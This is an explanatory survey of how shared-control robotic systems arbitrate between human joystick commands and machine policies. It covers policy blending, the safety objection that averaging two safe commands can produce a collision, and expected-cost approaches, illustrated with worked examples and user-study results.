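# How shared-control systems decide between human and machine commands

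## What a shared-control system has to decide

In a shared-control system, a person and a machine both issue commands to one device, such as a robot arm, wheelchair, drone, surgical instrument or car, and a rule determines what the device does. Many papers call this "shared autonomy". *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2025), traces the research back more than 40 years and notes some commercial efforts in semi-autonomous driving and car assembly.

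Engineers share control between a human and a machine because each tends to fall short alone. In robot navigation, for example, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report in *Shared control for autonomous robotic navigation* (2026) that fully autonomous and fully manual driving both remain difficult in real settings because the surroundings are uncertain and the robot is complex to operate.

### One decision, many times a second

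A person who wants one of several cups on a table, but cannot reach them, might steer a robot arm with a joystick. Robot arms typically have six joints, while a simple stick moves in two or three directions, so without help the person has to move the arm across the table, then lower it, then turn the wrist until the fingers line up with the handle. A computer with a camera could also drive the arm. It can locate the cups and plan a path to any of them, but it has no input specifying which cup the person wants.

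The system repeats the same cycle many times a second. It reads the stick and converts the reading into a *command*, an instruction to the device for the next instant, such as moving the hand straight ahead at ten centimetres a second. It also computes its own command from a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Suppose the policy takes the left-hand cup as the target and gives a command to move at the same speed, but thirty degrees to the left. The arm can make only one movement, so an *arbitration rule* turns the two commands into one that the motors carry out. The cycle then starts again with the hand a few millimetres further on. The person watches the movement and corrects for it, so each decision also affects the next command from the stick.

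*Authority* is how far one party's command determines what the device does at a given moment. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, write it as a weight between two commands:

u = α · u(machine) + (1 − α) · u(person), with α between 0 and 1

Here u is the command the device carries out. The person alone controls the device at α = 0, and the machine alone controls it at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the hand in the example would move about fifteen degrees to the left, slightly slower than either party commanded. Many arbitration rules don't average the two commands, but they all divide authority in some way.

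Some shared-control systems have no separate rule for dividing authority. Marcano and colleagues point out that a lane-keeping controller that pushes harder on the steering the further the car drifts gains authority as the error grows. Other designs make the decision in a separate layer, which may take into account the time left before a collision or the state of the driver. Who can override whom also depends on the hardware. A driver who pushes hard enough can override the computer if a steering column connects the driver's hands to the wheels, but the computer can be given final authority if only a wire connects them. The joystick arm is like the car with the wire, because only software connects the stick to the motors, so its designers can choose any rule.

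### Three uncertainties

Suppose the hand is well on its way to the cup on the left when the person pushes the stick hard to the right. The person's command and the machine's now conflict, and the system has to act before anyone can explain why they do.

The machine may be wrong about which cup the person wants. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists this problem among the limits of full autonomy, because only the user knows the goal and a machine cannot easily deduce it in most real environments. Estimating the goal from indirect evidence, mainly the person's past commands and sometimes the direction of their gaze, is called *intent inference*. Early in a reach, there is little evidence. If two cups stand one behind the other, the person would give the same command for either one until the hand has almost arrived.

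The machine's picture of the table may also be wrong. The camera may have missed a glass jug that the person can see, or someone may have moved the cup. In *Study and Development of Techniques for Automatic Control of Remote Manipulators*, a report for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Shaket and Leal (1976) wrote that sensors are never complete or perfectly accurate, so the picture they give is always "a distorted partial truth". They advised treating sensory information as suspect until several sources had verified it, and assuming nothing about whether the arm had obeyed a command until some evidence came back. At least one recent system, described by Hagenow and colleagues, builds this kind of doubt into its arbitration by shifting authority back to the person as the robot's visual measurements degrade.

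Finally, the push may have been a mistake, perhaps because the person has a tremor or looked away. Some users of assistive robots have no joystick and give commands through electrical signals from their muscles or brain. These signals are so coarse that users typically can't complete the task without help. Ability and attention also change from minute to minute. Marcano and colleagues found that in cars, the driver's state and effort strongly influence how systems calculate authority. Hagenow and colleagues cite a collision-avoidance method that measures the operator's attention and allows closer passes to obstacles when the operator is highly engaged.

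These explanations call for opposite responses. The arm should go right if the person has changed cups or seen the jug, but continue left if the person's hand slipped. The stick may give the same reading in every case. Certainty on one point also doesn't help with the others, since a machine may identify the right cup but misjudge its position by three centimetres. Much of the difference between rival arbitration rules depends on which of these errors their designers most want to avoid.

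### Shared control and its neighbours

Under full autonomy, the machine's policy drives the arm and the person issues no commands while it moves, so there are no conflicting commands to resolve. But McMahan and colleagues argue that taking users out of the loop reduces their own autonomy and may lead to poor performance and less engagement.

Under supervisory control, which the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan proposed in the 1960s, the person sets goals and the machine carries them out. For example, the person might type "bring the blue cup" and the machine would do all the steering. In a similar system designed by Shaket and Leal, the operator gave a command in terms of the task, and a planner broke it into small steps such as opening the jaws, turning the wrist or moving the hand to a given point. The machine still has to interpret the instruction, but it no longer has to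 infer the goal from the movements of a control stick.

Traded control lets only one party give commands at a time. The person might steer the hand to within reach of the blue cup, then press a button to let the machine grasp it. According to Marcano and colleagues, most advanced driver-assistance systems, including commercial autopilots, work this way.

Unlike all of these, shared control in the strict sense has both parties working on the same task at the same time. Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank defined it this way in 1978, and researchers have debated its exact boundaries ever since. A narrower definition by David Abbink and colleagues also requires that both parties keep sensing and acting throughout, and that each could do the task alone under ideal circumstances. Marcano and colleagues use this definition to select the steering systems they review. The definition excludes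 lane-departure warnings, which only alert the driver, and anti-lock brakes, which do something no driver could do alone. It also excludes systems that split a job into separate parts, such as those where the driver steers while the machine works the pedals.

Robotics researchers tend to be less strict. Hagenow and colleagues include split jobs in their survey, along with some traded and supervisory systems, and treat "shared control" and "shared autonomy" as interchangeable. Others have tried to distinguish the terms. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) reserves "shared autonomy" for designs in which the robotic system adapts its own level of autonomy.

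The looser usage has some merit, because the boundaries depend partly on timescale. Traded control also determines who moves the arm at a given moment. In the notation above, it is the case where α takes only the values 0 and 1.

### Origins in space robotics

Shared control developed where neither full autonomy nor direct human control would work. In space, machines were not reliable enough to operate alone, and poor perception and signal delays made it impractical to steer them directly from a distance. Freedy, Weltman and Lyman (1972), in *Learning control systems using computer with application to remote manipulation*, sorted the operator's difficulties into three groups: lost feedback, too much control information, and transmission delay.

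Hagenow and colleagues place the first appearance of the term "shared control" in the early 1970s, during the development of an "autonomous control subsystem" at JPL. *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control* (Freedy, Hull and colleagues, 1971) gives an early account of such a subsystem, in which control shifted from the operator to the computer as the computer learned. At first the operator had complete control of the manipulator and the computer only observed. The computer used its observations to build a policy from conditional probabilities, which were roughly how likely each action was given the surroundings and what the manipulator was doing. As the work went on, the computer took over more of the control, until the operator mainly started and stopped actions. In a pilot experiment, after a fairly short training period, the computer made most of the decisions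 and guided the manipulator satisfactorily through a series of tasks.

JPL later divided control differently. *Man-Machine Interface Issues in Space Telerobotics* describes a pilot system in which an operator drove a six-jointed arm with two joysticks while a computer handled some of the motions, using force and proximity sensors at the arm's hand. By switching automatic functions on or off from a menu during the task, the operator decided whether to control each direction of movement or leave it to the computer.

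Roboticists began using the phrase "shared autonomy" about twenty years after "shared control". One of its earliest uses was to describe ROTEX, a German experiment that flew on the Spacelab D2 mission in 1993. The German Aerospace Center's *ROTEX (1988–1993)* describes a small six-axis robot, mounted inside a laboratory rack, whose gripper had force and touch sensors, nine laser range finders and two tiny cameras. The robot assembled a grid structure, connected and disconnected a replaceable unit, and caught a free-floating object. Sometimes it followed a program, sometimes an astronaut on board steered it, and sometimes an operator on the ground steered it with machine support.

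Signals between the ground and the robot took five to seven seconds. A person who corrects a grasp from a picture several seconds old will usually correct it too late. The ROTEX team therefore had the operator steer by a predictive graphic simulation of the robot, and used sensor feedback at the robot for fine adjustments. The delay is negligible in the example of the joystick and the cups, but many current designs still divide control in this way, with the person supplying the general direction and the machine handling the last few centimetres.

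### Approaches in current research

To survey recent practice, Hagenow and colleagues searched two robotics journals and one large conference for papers from 2020 to 2024. They found 405 and kept the 195 that met their criteria, mainly that a paper had to implement shared control and not just mention it. Joysticks, keyboards and similar direct controls were the most common form of input (54 papers), and assistive robotics was the most common application (49 papers). In 111 of the papers, the main benefit to the person was better input, meaning that the machine refined an imperfect command.

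Optimization was the most common technique, with 41 papers. The designer writes down what counts as a good outcome, such as low effort or a safe distance from obstacles, and the computer searches for the command that scores best. Input blending, which combines the human and machine commands directly, came next with 32. Compliance control, which adjusts how readily a robot gives way when someone pushes it, accounted for 24 papers, and inference of the person's intent or goal for 22. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward, accounted for 20, eight of them from 2024. There were 18 papers on filtering and 12 on traded control. Methods built on large language models appeared only in 2024, in three papers. A paper could count under several headings.

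The figures don't reliably show which arbitration rule has the most support. Optimization is a mathematical tool that designers can use whether they want to alter the person's command as little as possible or have the machine do most of the work. The search also left out the specialist venues that publish much of the research on driving and surgery, and many of the papers describe systems tested on few people or none.

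### Four rival rules

In *policy blending*, the arm carries out a weighted average of the person's command and the machine's, often with more weight on the machine's as its confidence about the intended cup rises. In a second approach, the machine chooses, at each instant, the action that helps most on average across all the cups the person might want, weighted by how likely each cup is. A *minimal-intervention filter* passes the person's command through unchanged unless it would lead to danger, and then changes it only as much as safety requires. In *traded control*, one party controls the arm at a time, and every transfer is explicit.

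## First position: blend the two commands

The simplest way to turn two commands into one is to average them. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, named this approach policy blending and wrote it as

executed command = (1 − α)U + αP

Blending uses the weighted average from the previous section, where U is the person's command and P is the machine's command, a prediction of what the person wants the arm to do next. The blend weight α can change at every cycle, and choosing it is most of the design work.

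Blending is appealing partly because it needs only two commands and one number, and it works with any planner that can produce P. As long as α stays below 1, the person keeps some control, because every movement of the stick changes what the arm does. If the machine's command is right, averaging also shrinks the person's mistakes. At α = 0.5, a push 20 degrees off course moves the arm only 10 degrees off course, so someone with a coarse interface can succeed with inputs that would otherwise miss.

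The two commands might cancel out. If the person pushes right at 10 cm/s, the machine commands 10 cm/s to the left and α is 0.5, the arm stands still. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the person can always get the arm moving by pushing some other way, except in contrived cases where the machine opposes every possible push with exactly the weight that cancels it, or holds all the authority while commanding no movement. The proof guarantees only that some push will move the arm, which is less than a user needs. In *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, Loke, Goh and colleagues cite earlier work in which blending schemes deadlocked or behaved unpredictably when the person's intent was unclear.

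Dragan and Srinivasa also showed that many older methods fit the formula. Some systems push a robot away from obstacles with an imaginary repulsive force. In the formula, that force supplies P, and α is constant. Others guide the user along a fixed path, called a virtual fixture, as a ruler guides a pencil. Here P is the user's input projected onto the path, and α sets how stiff the guide is. A robot that takes over the grasp once it is close to an object has an α that jumps from 0 to 1. This common notation makes the methods easier to compare, but it is weaker evidence for averaging than it may seem, because any executed command fits the formula if the designer is free to choose P and α.

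### Inferring the goal from the path

To compute P, the machine must predict the person's goal. The crudest method picks whichever object is nearest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic" prediction because it ignores how the hand got there. Their better method also uses the hand's starting point. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for inferring people's goals from their actions.

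The method starts with a *cost*, a number that is low for good paths and high for bad ones. Path length is a simple choice. It assumes that people heading for a goal tend to take cheap paths but make mistakes, so that the probability of a path falls exponentially as its cost rises. Partway through a reach, the hand has gone from its start S to its present position H, and the rest of the path is unknown. In principle the machine should add up every possible way of finishing. That takes too long for an arm with many joints, so it considers only the cheapest finish and compares the total with the cheapest route from the start:

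P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−[C(S→H) + C\*(H→goal) − C\*(S→goal)])

C is the cost of the path the hand has taken, C\* is the cost of the cheapest route between two points, and P(goal) is how likely the goal was before the hand moved. The sum in square brackets is the cost of the detour. If going to a cup by way of H costs far more than going straight there, the person probably doesn't want that cup. (The full approximation has another factor, for how sharply cost rises around the best path, which cancels out when the cost is quadratic.)

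Suppose the left-hand cup is 40 cm from the start and the right-hand cup is 50 cm away. The hand has moved 20 cm and is now 30 cm from the left cup and 31 cm from the right one. Reaching the left cup this way takes 50 cm, a detour of 10 cm. Reaching the right cup takes 51 cm, a detour of 1 cm. The nearest-object rule would choose the left cup, but the path so far makes the right one more likely. If the model counts 10 cm as one unit of path length and the cups were equally likely at first, the right cup now has a probability of about 71%. If 5 cm counts as one unit, the figure is 86%. The designer's choice of scale affects how confident the machine is, but not which cup it favors.

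On recorded movements from their user study, Dragan and Srinivasa found that the path-based method identified the correct object for significantly more of the reach than the nearest-object rule did. The target was always the farther of two objects, which put the nearest-object rule at a disadvantage, but the path-based method still did better after they accounted for this.

They also looked for cases where it would fail. When two objects are in line with the starting point, both get the same probability until the hand reaches the nearer one, and a slight wobble shifts the estimate towards the farther one. Some users moved one joint at a time, which produces long, odd-looking paths for which a cost based on length gives wrong estimates.

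Once the machine has a goal, it plans a route there, and the next step along that route becomes P. The cost function it uses for planning can differ from the one it uses for inference, because the aim is to do what the user wants even if the user's commands are clumsy.

### Timid and aggressive weights

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should rise with the machine's confidence in its prediction. One measure they suggest assumes that a predicted goal becomes more likely as the hand approaches it:

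c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where c is the confidence, d is the distance to the predicted goal, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With d = 0.2 m and D = 0.5 m, c is 0.6. Confidence of this kind can be badly misplaced, since the hand may pass close to one cup on its way to another.

A *timid* rule raises α with confidence but stops at a ceiling, so the machine never takes full control. An *aggressive* rule gives the machine full control once confidence passes a threshold. Suppose the timid rule sets α to c, up to a ceiling of 0.5, and the aggressive rule sets α to 0 up to a threshold of 0.4 and to 1 above it. The person commands (10, 0) cm/s, or 10 cm/s forwards and nothing sideways. The machine commands (6, 8) cm/s, the same speed in a different direction.

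| Distance to predicted cup | Confidence | Timid rule | Aggressive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | α = 0, arm moves (10, 0) | α = 0, arm moves (10, 0) |
| 0.35 m | 0.3 | α = 0.3, arm moves (8.8, 2.4) | α = 0, arm moves (10, 0) |
| 0.2 m | 0.6 | α = 0.5, arm moves (8, 4) | α = 1, arm moves (6, 8) |

At 0.2 m, the timid rule produces a compromise that neither the person nor the machine commanded. The aggressive rule carries out the machine's command exactly, so it no longer guarantees that the person always has some influence.

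Later systems set α in different ways. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) raises α with confidence but caps it at 0.8, because earlier studies had found that users prefer to keep control and correct the robot. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) multiplies two confidences, one in the inferred target and one in the robot's ability to act on its own. If the machine's confidence were 0.9 that the cup is the target but only 0.5 in its own steering, its weight would be 0.45. For an arm that people steer through a brain implant, *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) adds a rule that lowers the machine's share when the two commands differ greatly, so that the user can break away.

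A constant weight would be simpler still, but it transfers poorly from one scene to another. In *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, Maeda (2022) simulated a robot following a recorded path, with a virtual operator that steered away whenever an obstacle came close. To keep as much robot autonomy as possible, Maeda looked for the highest α that still avoided a collision. It was 0.1 with the obstacle in one place and 0.6 with the same obstacle in another. Designers can make α depend on circumstances, but then they have to tune a function instead of a number. In *Natural Gradient Shared Control*, Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that a function that suits every user and task is tedious to find, and that a badly tuned blend may be worse than following either party alone.

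### The best weight for two noisy readings

Under certain conditions, there is no need to tune the weight, because statistics supplies it. Suppose there is one ideal command x, and the person's command h and the machine's command m are both imperfect readings of it:

h = x + e(h) and m = x + e(m)

The errors e(h) and e(m) average zero and are independent of each other, with typical sizes (standard deviations) σh and σm. The blend (1 − α)h + αm then misses x by (1 − α)e(h) + αe(m), and its mean squared error is

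(1 − α)²σh² + α²σm²

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives −2(1 − α)σh² + 2ασm² = 0, so the best weight is

α = σh² / (σh² + σm²)

The noisier the person's command, the larger the machine's share should be. If the person's error is typically 3 cm/s and the machine's is 1 cm/s, α should be 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The blend's typical error is then about 0.95 cm/s, slightly better than the machine alone. If both errors are 2 cm/s, α should be 0.5 and the error falls to about 1.4 cm/s. In these conditions, a blend weighted this way is always more accurate than either command alone, even if one is much worse than the other. This is perhaps the best argument for averaging, which suits users with a tremor or a crude interface very well.

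For the formula to work, the designer has to know both error sizes, and squared error has to be a sensible measure of harm. Neither party can have a consistent bias, and they can't share a source of error, such as a misleading camera picture. Most importantly, both must be aiming at the same x. If the person wants the right-hand cup and the machine is steering precisely towards the left-hand one, σm may be tiny, and the formula will give almost all the authority to the machine even though it has the wrong target.

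*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) derives a weight of the same form from a more general model. The model describes the person, the machine and any surrounding obstacles with a joint probability distribution, and the machine carries out its part of the most probable combination. This reduces to linear blending only if the machine's possible plans form a bell curve, meaning one best plan with slight variations around it. In that case, a parameter for how closely the machine must follow the person takes the place of σh².

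### The 2012 user study

Dragan and Srinivasa compared the timid and aggressive rules by having eight students steer a robot arm by moving their own while a tracking system followed their bodies. Each trial had two objects on a table, and the student had to grasp the farther one. There were four types of task, and every student did each type with both rules. In two types, the experimenters told the machine which object was the target. In the other two, the machine assumed the nearest object was the target, and stayed wrong until the student's movements came closer to the correct one. Within each pair, one type put the target within easy reach and the other put it at the limit of what the interface could reach.

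Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks in which the machine was wrong took 30.1 seconds longer than those in which it was right. Overall, tasks took 19.4 seconds longer with aggressive help than with timid help. Timid help was faster on both easy and hard tasks when the machine was wrong. When the machine was right, the two kinds of help took about the same time on easy tasks, but aggressive help was faster for every student on hard tasks.

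The overall average also reflects the experimenters' decision to make the machine wrong half of the time. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore calculated how often a machine could be wrong before aggressive help stopped saving time overall, and got just under 16%. This implies that a mistaken takeover lost about five times as much time as a correct one saved. The exact figure deserves little weight, since it comes from eight students choosing between two objects, and they could correct every mistake by moving towards the right one. The tolerable error rate would be lower where a mistake breaks something.

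Students mostly preferred the type of help that made them faster. On hard tasks where the machine was wrong, some strongly preferred timid help even if it hadn't saved them much time. On hard tasks where the machine was right, some strongly preferred aggressive help and praised its precision. Opinions split on easy tasks where the machine was right, and some students chose timid help despite being slightly slower with it because they felt more in control.

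These results may explain a conflict between two earlier studies. In 2011, Hauser and a colleague found that users preferred full autonomy, while Kim and colleagues found that users preferred to steer by hand. The first study used a difficult planning problem on which autonomy was much faster, and the second used simple grasping tasks on which autonomy and manual control took about as long. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded in a longer version of their work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

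### Two safe commands can average into a crash

Trautman objected that blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, even when the machine has the right goal. Suppose the cup stands behind a glass jug. The person steers left around the jug, at (−7, 7) cm/s, where the first number is now the sideways speed and the second the forward speed. The machine steers right, at (7, 7). Either command alone would get the arm to the cup safely. A timid rule at its ceiling of 0.5 averages them to (0, 7), and the arm drives straight into the jug.

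Other weights avoid the crash but have drawbacks. With α = 0.9 the arm moves (5.6, 7), which clears the jug on the right but overrides the person's already safe choice. With α = 0.1 it moves (−5.6, 7), and the machine contributes almost nothing. Better intent inference wouldn't help, since both commands aim for the same cup and differ only in route. Blending can fail here because the safe commands form two separate groups with a gap between them. This set is nonconvex, meaning that a straight line between two of its members can pass outside it. Every weighted average of two commands lies on the line between them, so blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one.

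Trautman proved a general version of this result. If the probability distribution over either the person's or the machine's paths has more than one peak, linear blending is suboptimal for the combination of safety, efficiency and agreement between them. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that linear blending is sometimes "catastrophically" suboptimal, and that it can be very hard to predict when.

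Trautman raises a further objection, on statistical grounds, that a system like Dragan and Srinivasa's uses the same evidence twice. The person's commands help determine the goal behind P, then enter the average again as U. Trautman argues that no one has a principled way to correct the weight for this.

The alternative, *probabilistic shared control*, considers several possible routes and picks the one that best combines safety with agreement between the person and the machine. In the example, the machine's second-best route goes left around the jug, so it would help the person along that route. The geometric argument is convincing, but it can't show how often ordinary blends fail, and the 2015 paper reported no experiments.

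Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, later tested the idea in a wheelchair simulator. Ten able-bodied people completed a course of tight corridors and a narrow doorway with a joystick, a headrest with switches in it, and a switch that responds to sipping and puffing. They drove with no help, with linear blending and with probabilistic shared control. The average numbers of collisions for the two harder interfaces were:

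| Interface | No help | Linear blending | Probabilistic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Headrest switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both methods significantly reduced collisions with these interfaces, but neither significantly improved driving with the joystick. Headrest users generally preferred linear blending, and Ezeh and colleagues suggest that it was easier to learn because it restricted users' movement less. Collisions still occurred with probabilistic shared control because its planner used a coarse map of the corridor.

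The results support the objection less strongly than the theory would suggest. One reason may be that, in the version of blending tested, the planner's weight rose steeply near obstacles, which makes an even split less likely where it does most harm. A companion study, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), did find the newer method safer than linear blending, particularly for novices.

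### Repairs to the average

Defenders of blending can accept the geometric objection and correct the average. The most direct way is to check the blended command before the motors carry it out, and change it if it is unsafe. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which still counts linear blending among the most widely used methods, takes this general approach. A check can stop the arm from hitting the jug, but it doesn't determine which way around the arm should go. If the human and the machine keep giving the same commands, the arm may stop in front of the jug.

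Another way to repair blending is to choose the machine's command more carefully. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, call Trautman's case the "disagreement dilemma" and propose that the machine generate several routes, then blend the person's command with the route closest to what the person seems to intend. Averaging is much less dangerous here, because both commands pass the jug on the same side. They also argue that earlier probabilistic methods often reduce to linear blending in practice, because they model the person's intent as a single bell curve around the current input. Their system learns from demonstrations that people may take different routes to the same place, and they tested it with people using a keyboard and with monkeys using brain implants. The method requires extra computation, much of it on routes that no one takes.

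A designer can also give each direction of movement its own weight. In the jug example, the person and the machine agree on the forward speed and disagree only on the sideways speed. If the person gets all the sideways authority and the machine all the forward authority, the arm moves (−7, 7) and passes safely on the left. This works because the sideways weight is 0. A sideways weight of 0.5 would still send the arm into the jug, whatever the weights in the other directions. Separate weights are more useful for letting a person correct the height of the hand without disturbing the machine's control of the wrist.

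### Blending without a set of goals

Dragan and Srinivasa's method needs a list of the objects the person might want. Many newer robots have no such list. They run learned policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images directly into movements. The designer can still blend the person's command with the network's output, but there is no inferred goal, so the blending weight can't be based on confidence in that goal and must be set another way.

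Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, use agreement between the two commands. Their robot arm runs a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It has full control while the person gives no input. When the person does, the rule computes the cosine of the angle θ between the two commands and sets

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

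The machine has nearly all the authority when the commands point the same way, and the person has nearly all of it when they are opposed. When the commands are at right angles, as in the jug example, α is exactly 0.5, and this rule would send the arm into the jug. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can cause such collisions, and note that the user can back away by pushing directly against the machine's movement.

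They compared this rule with a fixed weight of 0.5 and with a takeover rule that gives the person full control during any input. Fourteen people used all three rules and also steered unaided.

| Success rate | Machine alone | Person alone | Fixed α = 0.5 | Agreement-based α | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |

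In simulation, the fixed blend was no better than steering unaided. Zhou and colleagues say this is likely because one task required a long movement opposite to the machine's, and a person with only half the authority makes little progress. On the real arm, even the fixed blend nearly doubled the success rate. The machine alone succeeded only one time in twelve, so blending can evidently help even when the machine's policy usually fails by itself. But the takeover rule, which never averages the two commands, did best on the real arm.

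*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) blends commands for a different purpose, to train the robot. In HG-DAgger, a common training method, a person watches the robot work and takes full control when it goes wrong, and the robot learns from the correction. BlenDAgger instead averages the two commands during the correction and trains the robot on the result. It doesn't assume a set of goals, and it uses separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation.

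Each weight depends on how similar the two commands are, how familiar the scene is compared with the robot's training data, and how hard the person is pushing. Similarity w and familiarity each go through the same curve,

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

where M is the strength of the push, from 0 to 1. Familiarity takes the place of w the second time, and the target for α is the product of the two results. If the commands agree perfectly and the scene is completely familiar, a light push of M = 0.2 gives α ≈ 0.91, a push of 0.5 gives 0.25, and a full push gives almost 0. The system then averages each target with the previous weight, so that authority doesn't jump.

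This rule handles the jug better than the one in SAPS. When the two commands are at right angles, the person gets almost complete control of horizontal movement, even with a light push. But with a light push and commands 45 degrees apart, α is about a half, and following the average could still cause a collision with a narrow obstacle between the two directions.

Smith and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with two team members giving the corrections. After five rounds of training, the robot scooped almonds into a bag unaided in 50% of attempts, compared with 15% with HG-DAgger, and put a can in a cupboard in 70%, compared with 40%. The gains were smaller on two simulated tasks, and on the easiest one both methods levelled off at about 90%. Fourteen novices finished tasks faster and spent less time intervening when their corrections were blended, but they reported no clear difference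 in workload and didn't find the robot's movement smoother.

The success rates measure how well the robot performs alone after training, so they are little evidence of how well blending works as a way to share control. Smith and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing three methods on a simulated coffee-making task: a complete takeover by the person (HG-DAgger), a fixed weight of 0.5, and an adaptive weight (the full rule). After three rounds, the robot succeeded 5% of the time with HG-DAgger, 15% with the fixed weight and 27% with the full rule. They also measured how long the arm took to move roughly as commanded once a person began to intervene. The median was 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger and 0.20 seconds with the full rule, but 1.15 seconds with the fixed weight.

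## Second position: choose the action that helps most across the person's possible goals

A confidence-based blend gives little help until the machine is confident about one goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call this approach "predict-then-act" and argue that it can leave people to do the hardest part alone. In their experiment, people positioned a robot-held fork above a piece of food. A blending system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and helped for only 31% of the time.

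One action can serve several goals. If three pieces of food lie on a plate, the fork has to point downwards whichever piece the person wants, so the robot can start turning it at once. The robot can therefore choose its next action without picking a goal, by judging how much each candidate action would help on average across the goals the person might have.

### A decision problem with a hidden goal

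In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell described shared control as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a sequence of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The machine knows where the arm and the objects are but not the person's goal, and it treats the person's commands as evidence about that goal. Every movement has a cost, and the ideal policy would minimize the expected total cost, taking into account what the machine might learn later.

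Finding that policy is generally intractable for an arm that moves continuously, so they use an approximation called *hindsight optimization*. At each cycle, the machine looks for the action a with the lowest value of

Σ p(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here x is the current state of the arm and its surroundings, u is the person's command, g is a possible goal, and p(g) is the probability that the person wants g, given the commands so far. Q_g(x, u, a) is the cost of taking action a now plus the lowest possible cost of finishing the job afterwards, if g were known to be the goal. The Σ sums over all the goals.

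Suppose the cost is the distance the hand travels. The hand is at (0, 0), and two equally likely cups stand at (−15, 60) and (15, 60), in centimetres, so each is 61.8 cm away. A 10 cm step straight ahead shortens the distance to both cups by about 9.65 cm. A 10 cm step towards the right-hand cup brings that cup 10 cm closer but the other only 8.6 cm closer, an average of 9.31 cm. Going straight ahead is therefore better, and the machine can start doing so without any information about which cup the person wants. The distance-based confidence in the previous section would still be zero here, because both cups are beyond its 50 cm limit.

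The best direction turns gradually as evidence comes in. If the right-hand cup were 80% likely, the best small step from the start would point about 8.5 degrees to the right, compared with 14 degrees for the cup. If the hand is level with the cups, at (0, 60), and they are equally likely, a step towards one takes it just as far from the other, so the expected saving is zero and the machine can only wait for the person. From that position, its help grows with confidence much as it does in blending.

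In these experiments, the arm moves at the sum of two velocities, one commanded by the person and one by the machine. The machine never scales down the person's command, but its own command can oppose it.

Javdani and colleagues estimate p(g) from the person's commands alone. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula compares the hand's present position with its starting point, so if the machine has been moving the hand, its own movements would count as evidence of what the person wants. The goal it already rated most likely would then seem even more likely. Suppose the person pushes the hand 10 cm towards the right-hand cup. For someone who wanted the left-hand cup, that push would add about 1.4 cm to the journey. If each extra centimetre makes a push less likely by a factor of e, this push is about a quarter as likely under the left-hand goal as under the right-hand one (e^−1.4 ≈ 0.25), so the probability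 of the right-hand cup rises from 50% to 80%.

The approximation treats the goal as if it will become known at the next instant. It therefore places no value on actions whose only benefit is information, such as moving the hand to a spot where the person's next push would show which of the two cups they want. Javdani and colleagues consider this a small loss, because the person supplies commands continuously and a robot that manoeuvred people into revealing their goals would probably frustrate them. They also assume that the goal stays fixed and is on the machine's list, and that people steer as though they had no help. To calculate the cost of finishing, they assume the person stops steering and the machine completes the task alone.

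In principle, this approach avoids Trautman's objection to averaging, because the machine evaluates the movement that will actually result. If a jug stands between the hand and the cups, driving into it carries a large penalty whichever cup the person wants, so the sum across goals rules it out. But this works only if the cost function penalizes collisions, and the one in both user studies counted only closeness to the target.

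### The grasping and feeding studies

In the grasping study, ten people with robotics experience steered a robot arm with two joysticks, one for horizontal movement and one for height. Each person picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with expected-cost help and once with blending. Both systems inferred the goal the same way, so the comparison mainly tests how each one used its estimate.

The feeding study analysed data from 22 able-bodied people, after excluding one who had misunderstood the instructions. Participants used a two-axis joystick to control a fork that could move in six ways, so they switched between three modes with a button. Once they had lined the fork up with one of three pieces of food, the robot speared the piece automatically. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: no help, blending, expected-cost help, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose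 the piece itself.

| Expected-cost help compared with blending | Grasping | Feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Shorter | Shorter |
| Success rate | No comparison, because people repeated failed grasps | Higher |
| Joystick input | Less | Less |
| Feeling of control | Lower | Lower |
| Preference | Leaned towards blending, not significantly | Ranked above blending |

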